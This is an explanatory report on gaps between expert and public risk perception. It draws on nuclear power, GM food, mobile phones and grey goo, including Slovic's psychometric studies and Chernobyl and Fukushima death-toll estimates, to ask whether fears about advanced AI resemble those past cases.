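# Technologies the public feared more than experts did, and whether advanced AI is one of them

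## The question and the terms it needs

Experts and the public often disagree about how dangerous a technology is, and researchers have measured the disagreement since the 1970s. Nuclear power is the standard example. *Rating the Risks* (1979), an American study, asked a panel of experts and three groups of lay people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts placed it far down the list.

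Genetically modified food, mobile phones and self-replicating nanomachines have since joined nuclear power as common examples of technologies that the public feared more than experts did. People who doubt that artificial intelligence threatens humanity often cite them. The question is whether *advanced AI* is another such example, or whether it is more like climate change, which scientists worried about more than the public did. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built.

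With nuclear power, people feared a reactor accident that would scatter radioactive material over a wide area and cause cancers for decades. The fear was already strong in the mid-1970s, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) strengthened it. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. Its opponents feared allergies, slow poisoning and the escape of altered genes into wild plants. These fears peaked in Europe in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when British newspapers began calling the products "Frankenfoods".

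Mobile phones emit weak radio waves, and in the early 1990s people began to worry that holding a handset to the head for years would cause a brain tumour. The worry later spread to phone masts near schools and, around 2019, to the 5G network. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating nanomachines, hypothetical molecule-sized devices that would build copies of themselves from surrounding material, might multiply out of control and consume the living world. Newspapers and politicians began discussing this possibility, known as "grey goo", in the early 2000s, although nobody had built such a machine.

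### Hazards, risks and the gap between experts and the public

The European Food Safety Authority's glossary entry *hazard* defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood that the harm will occur under specific conditions. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), illustrates the difference. A tiger is a hazard because it can kill, but it poses little risk to zoo visitors when it is behind a fence and a great deal of risk in the wild. BfR also counts the severity of the harm as part of the risk, and concedes that no standard definition exists across disciplines. In this report, risk means both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

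The distinction matters because the older disputes were about different things. BfR's assessors ask whether something can do harm, then what harm it does, then how much of it people encounter, and finally how likely harm is. Nobody doubts that the contents of a reactor core can kill, so the argument over nuclear power has mostly concerned likelihood and exposure, meaning how often cores will leak and what dose reaches the people nearby. The argument over mobile phones starts with the first question, whether radio waves that weak can damage tissue at all. The argument over grey goo starts even earlier, with whether the machine is physically possible.

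The *perception gap* is the difference between expert and public judgments of the same hazard. The public can see more risk than experts do or less, even within a single subject, as the psychologist Paul Slovic showed for radiation in *The perception gap* (2012). Surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find that the public sees high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste, and much lower risk in medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally out of the ground. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and its waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as riskier. Slovic attributes part of the gap to how much people trust those who manage a technology and whether they benefit from it directly. He cautions that knowledge alone does not explain the gap in any simple way.

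A *dread technology* is one whose danger the public rated well above the expert assessment. The name comes from risk researchers, who use *dread* for a cluster of qualities that make a hazard feel worse than its average death toll: people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. A second cluster, *unknown risk*, covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. A *climate-like hazard* is one that the relevant scientists rated as more serious than the public did. Nuclear power is therefore a dread technology and radon a climate-like hazard, though people worry about radiation in both cases. These labels describe who worried more, not who was right.

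Two further terms come from forecasting. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that set. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), give the example of car insurance. To estimate one driver's risk, an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and then narrows the set by age or type of car.

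The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives a less tidy example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year's work he asked the members how much longer they needed, and their guesses centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. Those other teams were the reference class, and the 40 percent was the base rate of failure. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. He calls so close a match a fluke, and recommends that forecasters start from the base rate and adjust it for the particulars of the case.

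### The optimistic argument

The case for calm about AI often takes the form of a list. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, sets grey goo and Frankenfoods beside killer robots as overblown panics of a familiar type. Others add that false alarms have victims. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), argues that exaggerated fear of reactors stifled nuclear power and so led to millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. He fears that exaggerated concern about AI will do similar damage. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

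1. The public has repeatedly overrated the danger of novel, dreaded technologies.
2. Experts judged those technologies to be safer, and the experts were right.
3. Alarm about AI is of the same kind.
4. So an AI catastrophe is improbable.

Surveys that ask experts and lay people about the same list of hazards are relevant to premise 1. They can show that a gap existed, but calling a hazard "overrated" also requires an independent measure of the danger. The timing of the fear matters too. In an essay that the technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes at length, Jim Prosser argues that disasters killed nuclear power in the United States, and that the industry's bad communication had merely left it with no trust to draw on when they came. The nuclear pioneer Alvin Weinberg had admitted in 1976 that the industry had badly misjudged public acceptance. Prosser also points to more than a hundred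 planned American reactors that utilities cancelled after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If he is right, novelty alone does not explain the alarm, because some of it was a response to real accidents.

The evidence needed for Premise 2 differs by technology. For nuclear power, it consists of accident records and models of the harm from small doses of radiation; for GM food, feeding trials and decades of consumption; for mobile phones, population studies and animal experiments; and for grey goo, only physical theory. Researchers can check a claim about reactor deaths against hospital and death registers, but they have no such records for checking a calculation about a machine that nobody has built. The experts may therefore have been right about all four technologies, but with much stronger evidence for some than for others.

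Evidence that the people who know AI best are as alarmed as the public, or more so, would count against premise 3. Some of this evidence comes from attitude surveys, and some from forecasts by AI experts, ordinary members of the public and *superforecasters*, generalists chosen for a record of accurate short-range predictions. One reason to doubt the premise is that in 2023 over 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

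The step to the conclusion is an inference from a base rate, so it depends on which cases go into the reference class. A class made up only of false alarms will make a new alarm look false too. One could equally list dangers that people worried about too little, as the blog Astral Codex Ten does with tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises trying several reference classes and thinking harder if their statistics disagree. For AI they disagree widely. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) found that different ways of choosing and combining them gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class, so past cases offer qualitative lessons but no probability. They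 direct this argument at alarming forecasts, but it applies equally to a reassuring forecast based on reactors and GM maize.

### Where AI might belong

Three answers are in contention:

- AI is another dread technology, and the public is overrating it as it overrated the others.
- AI is a climate-like hazard, and the experts' greater worry is the better guide.
- AI fits neither class, because its experts are too divided for the public to be clearly above or below them.

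The comparison between AI and GM food dates back to at least 2018, when the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, newly elected president of the British Science Association, warned of a public backlash against AI like the one against GM crops at the start of the century, as Laursen reported in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (2018). Al-Khalili was predicting how the public would react, and his prediction is compatible with any view of how dangerous AI is. The extinction statement of 2023 favours the climate-like answer, though we cannot tell from 350 signatures what the rest of the field thinks.

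Evidence that experts disagree about AI's dangers is easy to find but harder to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have put every risk at 12.5 percent, so the experts agreed a little, but not much. However, they were ranking dangers, and people who disagree about which danger comes first may still agree that the total is large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar kind of agreement, with 77 percent of the AI experts in its sample agreeing that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously. Yet 63 percent did not know the term "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety research, which holds that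 systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. It is therefore unclear who counts as an expert on AI's dangers, since building AI systems and studying how they might go wrong are different specialities.

### Everyday harms and catastrophe

"AI risk" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Everyday harms* are those caused by ordinary use of AI, such as biased decisions, false answers, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. An *AI catastrophe* is an event caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) dies within five years. It does not have to end in extinction. The threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026.

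The same person can take one meaning seriously and dismiss the other. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’* reports that Ng granted that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentrated power, but said he could not see how it could lead to human extinction. He accepts that the everyday harms are a hazard and expects the benefits to outweigh them, but he doubts that there is any extinction hazard. His disagreement with the alarmed researchers is therefore over whether a hazard exists, the same early stage as the disputes over phones and grey goo.

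The public may also fear one of the two more than experts do, and the other less. It worries about everyday harms. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that in 2024 roughly six in ten adults across 29 countries feared that AI would take over many jobs. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Chapman University found in October 2026 that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. If AI experts worry less than the public about jobs and politics, the perception gap on everyday harms resembles the one over GM food.

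There are signs that the public considers larger harms less likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, while the public's figure was 35 percent. An event of that size falls far short of a catastrophe, however, and the public seems more worried in polls about the worst outcome. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, cited in the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that a Politico poll in September 2026 also found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity.

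The public gives a 35 percent chance to an accident with 50 deaths, yet a majority also thinks the end of humanity likely. These findings are hard to reconcile, but they come from different samples and different tasks. Someone who ticks "somewhat likely" commits to no number or date, whereas respondents to the forecasting survey had to give both. People may also agree with a pollster's statement about a fear without being much concerned by it. Ng cites a large British study of messages about AI in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Whether the public is more or less alarmed than experts about catastrophe may depend on whether researchers ask people to agree with a statement, give a probability or do something about it.

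## How experts and lay people rank hazards

The study of how people rank hazards grew out of a dispute over how much danger a society should accept. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the answer from accident statistics. He assumed that society had already reached a near-optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so the death rates people tolerated showed what they found acceptable. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes Starr's best-known result, that for the same benefit people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things they don't, such as food preservatives. The three psychologists, who worked at a research firm in Oregon, doubted Starr's assumption and decided to ask people directly.

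### Thirty activities and four groups

In 1978 they gave a questionnaire to members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses. For *Rating the Risks*, a year later, they compared 40 League members with 30 college students, 25 members of the Active Club (a club for business and professional people) and 15 experts in risk assessment. Everyone considered the risk of dying from each of the 30 activities and technologies. They put the list in order, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. These are the ranks for eleven of the items, with 1 as the riskiest:

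| Activity or technology | Experts | League members | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
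| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

Swimming produced a wider gap between experts and lay people than nuclear power did. Students ranked swimming last and the experts ranked it tenth, a difference of 20 places, compared with 19 for nuclear power. Lay people also disagreed among themselves. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth and saw much less danger in pesticides and spray cans than the other two lay groups did.

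None of these groups represented the American public. The researchers described the League members as generally liberal and environmentally minded, and *Images of disaster* (1979), their fuller study of attitudes to nuclear power, also relied mostly on the League and the University of Oregon. But the ranking has lasted. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The new order of risks correlated 0.83 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. Nuclear power came second with a score of 64, behind handguns at 77, while X-rays scored 20.

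People did not always want action on the hazards they rated as high-risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber asked how much safer each item would have to be, the people who had rated the risks wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer, but wanted almost no change for handguns. In 1978, people wanted larger safety improvements for the items they rated as riskier, but that correlation had disappeared by 2013.

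### Ordinary years and disastrous years

One might guess that lay people ranked nuclear power first because they thought reactors were killing thousands of people a year. They did not think so. In *Rating the Risks*, League members and students also estimated how many Americans each activity killed in an average year. For nuclear power the typical answer was 20 deaths among League members and 27 among students, the lowest figure for any of the 30 items. The technical estimate was about 100. (The typical answer here is the geometric mean, an average that stops a few enormous answers from swamping the rest.)

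The researchers then asked how many times higher the toll would be if the next year were particularly disastrous. This ratio is the disaster multiplier. For most hazards it was below 3, as the League members' answers show:

| Activity or technology | Technical estimate of yearly deaths | League estimate, average year | League disaster multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 1.9 |
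| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 1.6 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 130 | 280 | 3.0 |
| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 107 |

The students' multiplier for nuclear power was 88. Multiplying 20 by 107 gives a little over 2,000 deaths in a disastrous year, but almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official benchmark at the time was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against such an accident in any one year, with 100 reactors running, were about 2,000,000 to 1.

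Lay people and experts therefore disagreed mainly about how deadly a very bad year could be. A quarter of the respondents imagined a disaster at least 30 times deadlier than the official worst case. The comparison is inexact because the official figure leaves out people who would die of cancer years later, whom some respondents may have counted. Respondents also had to assume that the year was disastrous, so their answers don't show how likely they thought such a year was. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that, in other questionnaires, opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident likely within their lifetimes and expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions.

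The exact numbers are uncertain, because the form of a question can change such estimates greatly. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die. Their average answer was 393. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their answers implied a rate of 6 per 100,000. But League members answered the same question about cars and reactors, so its wording cannot easily explain why the multiplier was below 2 for cars and above 100 for reactors.

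A disaster can also have effects out of proportion to its death toll. Some analysts had proposed that an accident killing N people should count as N^a, with a greater than 1. If a is 2, one accident with 100 deaths counts as 10,000, while 100 accidents with one death each add up to 100. But Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and disrupted the whole nuclear industry. No formula based on deaths alone would have predicted that. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic and colleagues suggest that people also treat an accident as information about what else could go wrong, especially when they do not understand the technology well.

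### How nine scales become two factors

To find out what else influenced judgments of risk, the researchers had all four groups rate the 30 items on nine scales. The table covers four of the items and six of the scales, each of which runs from 1 to 7. The figures are the averages Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained in 2013.

| Scale | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
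| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to kills many at once (7) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Faced calmly (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Certainly not fatal (1) to certainly fatal (7) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The other three scales concern how soon death follows, how well the people exposed know the risk, and how well scientists know it. Aviation matches nuclear power on deaths per accident and on how deadly an accident is, but its overall risk score was 34, compared with 64 for nuclear power. The potential to kill many people at once is evidently not enough to put a technology at the top of the list. People also choose to fly and have done so for a long time.

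Many of the scales rise and fall together. In the 2013 data the correlation between the first two rows of the table, across all 30 items, was −0.80, so a hazard that people saw as involuntary was usually one they saw as uncontrollable. Factor analysis is a way of replacing such overlapping scales with a few composite ones. The researcher first averages everyone's ratings, which gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and computes the correlation between every pair of scales. The next step is to find the weighted sum

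F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible, where each z is a hazard's standardised rating on one scale and each w is the weight of that scale. A second sum, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The researcher then rotates the two axes so that each scale depends mainly on one of them.

This procedure produced two sums, or factors, called dread and unknown risk. Researchers named them by interpreting the scales that carry the most weight, and those scales have changed somewhat. Involuntariness was associated with unknown risk in 1978, but by 2013 it contributed strongly to dread. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

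Dread matters most for lay opinion. The more lay people dread a hazard, the riskier they judge it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. In the 1979 data, a formula combining ratings of dread and deadliness with people's estimates of deaths in average and disastrous years closely matched the risk ratings of students and League members, with a correlation of 0.95.

These early studies covered only some of the four technologies. In 1979, nuclear power was rated at or near the bad extreme on all nine scales. In a later, larger study of 81 hazards, which Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987, reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unknown risk. DNA technology, which is used to make GM food, was at the far end of unknown risk but scored lower on dread than reactors. Mobile phones were not on the list, but microwave ovens, which also emit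 radio-frequency energy, scored high on unknown risk and low on dread. Phone masts would probably score higher on dread than phones, because people choose to carry a phone but do not choose to live near a mast. Nobody rated grey goo, but it would score close to the maximum on both factors, since it is described as new, invisible, uncontrollable and fatal to everyone.

The two factors describe average answers better than individual ones. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the same scales explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation when he analysed each person's answers separately. He also argued that people may dread something because they think it risky, rather than the reverse. The results also depend on the method. When asked which hazards resembled each other, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, though homicide's profile on the scales is quite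 different. In one such study, people saw nuclear power and ordinary electric power as similar, perhaps because both produce electricity. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people have no single mental map of hazards.

### Are the experts more accurate?

The experts' 1979 risk ratings correlated 0.92 with technical estimates of yearly deaths. The three lay groups' ratings had correlations between 0.50 and 0.62. Many readers have taken this to mean that experts see risk as it is, while the public is biased.

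The evidence for that reading is thin. The 15 experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist, so most of them were judging most of the 30 items from outside their own field. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic characteristics that affect judgments of risk. Men, for example, tend to rate hazards lower than women do, so a mostly male panel of experts would tend to give lower ratings than the public even if its training had no effect.

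Finding little evidence of a difference does not show that there is none. The gap over nuclear power, at least, has appeared with other groups of experts, including the radiation specialists Slovic surveyed. Rowe and Wright's criticism weakens the claim that expertise caused the gap more than the claim that the gap exists.

A fairer test of accuracy would use experts in a single field and ask them for frequencies of death, since people can understand the word "risk" in different ways. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) ran such a test on insurance underwriters and university students in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die of the listed causes, but ranked them in roughly the right order. Wright and colleagues questioned the assumption that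 expert risk assessors are better at judging the size of risks.

Experts can also be overconfident when they have to go beyond their data. *Facts vs. Fears* describes an experiment in which professional mechanics saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Mechanics who saw the full diagram attributed 6 percent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with three branches removed, so their "other" share should have risen to 44 percent, but it rose only to 21.5 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omission as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because lay people given the same test went from 8 percent to only 14 when they should have reached 47. Seven internationally known engineers did worse when they predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation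 fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found large differences between toxicologists and the public, and among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people.

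Sjöberg also cautions against attributing experts' calm to their knowledge, because people choose their professions. Someone who thinks nuclear power is reasonably safe is more likely to train as a nuclear engineer than someone who fears it. Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg found that Swedish teenagers on science and technology courses already viewed nuclear power more favourably than their classmates on other courses. Part of the gap may therefore exist before the experts learn anything that might reassure them. Selection could also work in the other direction, in a field that attracts people who are worried. This does not show that either group is mistaken, but it makes agreement within a profession weaker evidence than it appears.

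Feelings also influence both groups. Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others coined the term *affect heuristic* for the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by whether one likes it. In their experiments, people who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. The link between high benefit and low risk grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link across their 30 items, but different people rated the risks and the benefits, so their test could not detect the habit in individuals.

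Slovic's group found the same habit in members of the British Toxicological Society. The toxicologists first made quick, intuitive ratings of 30 chemicals as good or bad. They then judged the risk of exposure to each chemical at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The risk should have been low for every chemical at that dose, yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists rated the chemicals they disliked as riskier. The median correlation between liking and risk was −0.50.

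### A different idea of risk

On Slovic and his colleagues' account, experts and lay people were partly answering different questions when they rated risk, so lay ratings were more than a poor attempt at counting deaths. In the 1979 study, the experts rated the nine qualities much as the other groups did, so they too saw nuclear power as catastrophic and dreaded. But they left those qualities out when they rated its risk, while lay people included them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, therefore describe lay views of risk as consistent, reasonable and richer than the view of most technical experts.

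The reply is a good one where values are concerned. Someone who minds one accident that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each has not made an arithmetic mistake. It is also reasonable to care whether a risk is voluntary and whether the people who bear it receive the benefits, and a count of yearly deaths leaves out both.

But lay people also get facts wrong. In a study of 41 causes of death, students and League members thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Even after the researchers allowed for the true frequencies, people's estimates correlated 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths reported in two American newspapers. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the *availability heuristic*, the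 habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, though they add that public concern may also shape what newspapers print. A person's rating of nuclear power can therefore reflect both a defensible dislike of catastrophes and a mistaken belief about how large they would be, and we can't tell from the rating alone how much each contributes.

We also can't tell from the rankings who was right. The researchers could compare people's answers about car accidents and handguns with counts of actual victims, but experts had calculated the death toll for nuclear power from processes they did not fully understand. When a panel of experts agrees with such a figure, it shows only that experts agree with each other. In 1978, an official review of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the study's margins of error were too narrow, though the reviewers could not say by how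 much.

The physicist John Holdren, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, had the more basic objection that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis far exceeds the tiny probability it produces. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has missed something that makes the real figure 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake alone then contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the calculated risk. Holdren's objection does not show that the public's figure of 100,000 deaths was any better. The first big accident, at Three Mile Island, did not settle the matter either, since some people took it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, and others as proof that the safety systems worked.

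## Nuclear power: accident records and dose models

Nuclear power has the longest safety record of the four technologies. Researchers usually measure it in deaths per terawatt-hour, the number of people an energy source has killed divided by the electricity it has produced. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. *Nuclear Energy* (Hannah Ritchie and Pablo Rosado, Our World in Data, 2020) puts coal at 24.6 deaths per TWh and nuclear power at about 0.03. At those rates, powering a town of 150,000 people entirely with coal would cause about 25 early deaths a year, while powering it with nuclear would cause about one every 33 years.

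The nuclear figure comes from a short sum. Ritchie and Rosado count 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. They divide the total by the world's nuclear output from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.028 deaths per TWh

The result depends on what counts as a nuclear death. Of the 2,747 people in the sum, 2,313 died because of the evacuation around Fukushima, not because of radiation. The sum leaves out smaller accidents, any cancers among uranium miners, and the cancers that models predict among the millions of people who received small doses. Most of the coal deaths, by contrast, are modelled. Nobody can identify which people a power station's soot killed, so epidemiologists estimate the number from the link between pollution and death rates. A fair comparison would include modelled deaths on both sides.

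### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed two workers. Another 134 plant workers and firefighters developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose, and 28 of them died of it within weeks. (In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), Robert Gale, a doctor who treated the victims, counts three deaths from the explosion and 29 from radiation.) By 2006, 19 more of the 134 had died, five of them from cancer and most of the others from causes unrelated to radiation.

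Children were the other group that clearly suffered. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, got into milk and collected in their thyroid glands. Doctors recorded 19,233 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in the affected regions. The United Nations committee on radiation attributes about a quarter of these, or about 4,800, to the fallout. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and only 15 of the patients had died by 2005. Ritchie and Rosado assume that 2 to 8 percent of the cases attributed to fallout will eventually be fatal, which gives 96 to 385 deaths. Their total of 433 uses the top of that range and includes all 19 later deaths among the plant workers and firefighters.

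The main dispute is over how many other people Chernobyl has killed or will kill. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected about 4,000 deaths. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die*, nearly all of these were future cancers among the some 600,000 people with the highest exposure: 200,000 emergency workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. Estimates that included the rest of Europe ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. The Week's *Chernobyl toll disputed* reported that Greenpeace estimated more than 90,000 cancer deaths.

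Projections of this kind start from the collective dose, which is the sum of everybody's individual doses. The unit is the sievert, a measure of radiation weighted for the harm it does to the body. InDaily (2016) cites an estimate by the International Atomic Energy Agency of 600,000 sieverts over 50 years for the Chernobyl fallout. Radiation specialists commonly assume about 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, so the projection is:

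600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 deaths

The multiplication relies on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe minimum. Under this model, one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) to each of a thousand people is expected to cause as many cancers as one sievert to a single person. The UN committee and the International Commission on Radiological Protection advise against using collective dose to count deaths, because tiny, uncertain risks add up to a large number across a big enough population. *The Chernobyl death toll*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, counters that there is no other way to estimate the total, and that the UN's own figure of 4,000 came from the same method.

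Replacing 433 with the higher estimates changes the nuclear death rate considerably:

| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh | Coal's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | 870 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 380 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 | 130 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 | 38 |
| 90,000 | 0.95 | 26 |

Chernobyl would have to have killed about 2.4 million people for nuclear power to match coal's death rate per unit of electricity. Even the most extreme claim in circulation, of nearly a million deaths, gives nuclear power a rate of about 10 deaths per TWh, less than half of coal's. The coal figure is probably too low, since it comes from a 2007 study of European power stations with good pollution controls. Ritchie and Rosado calculate that newer research on air pollution would raise coal's world average to between 93 and 224 deaths per TWh.

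The comparison with renewable energy is less secure because it depends on how many people Chernobyl killed. Ritchie and Rosado describe nuclear, wind (0.04 deaths per TWh) and solar power (0.02) as about equally safe, which holds if Chernobyl killed a few hundred people. If it killed 60,000, nuclear power has been about 16 times as deadly per TWh as wind, though still safer than gas (2.8) or hydropower (1.3, nearly all from one dam failure in China).

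### Fukushima and the meaning of "not discernible"

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactor cores melted. The accident killed nobody outright. The Japanese government has attributed one later death, of a worker with lung cancer, to radiation. More than 160,000 people left the area, some under orders and others out of fear, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. By September 2020 officials had attributed 2,313 deaths to the strain of the evacuation, including the disruption of medical care and the removal of frail people from care homes. The number is uncertain because the earthquake and tsunami had devastated the same region. No one knows how many people radiation would have harmed if everyone had stayed.

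The UN committee, UNSCEAR, reviewed the health evidence in its 2020/2021 report. Its main conclusion, in the words of the UN Information Service (2021), was that future health effects of the Fukushima radiation "are unlikely to be discernible". In the first round of thyroid screening, doctors examined more than 300,000 young people and found 116 actual or suspected cancers, far more than expected. UNSCEAR attributed the increase to the sensitive ultrasound equipment, which detects growths that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say* adds that doctors used equivalent equipment in three prefectures that the fallout had not reached, and found cysts and nodules at rates just as high.

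UNSCEAR's report uses "not discernible" for an increase too small to stand out from the normal variation in disease, and explicitly distinguishes this from an absence of risk. For example, among people in Fukushima Prefecture who were under six or not yet born at the time of the accident, about 640 would be expected to develop leukaemia during their lives even without it. Chance alone makes such a number vary by roughly its square root, here about 25, so the actual count would probably fall between 590 and 690. UNSCEAR's models imply 10 to 50 extra cases from the radiation. A final count of 680 could therefore include 40 cases caused by radiation or none, and statisticians could not tell which from the count.

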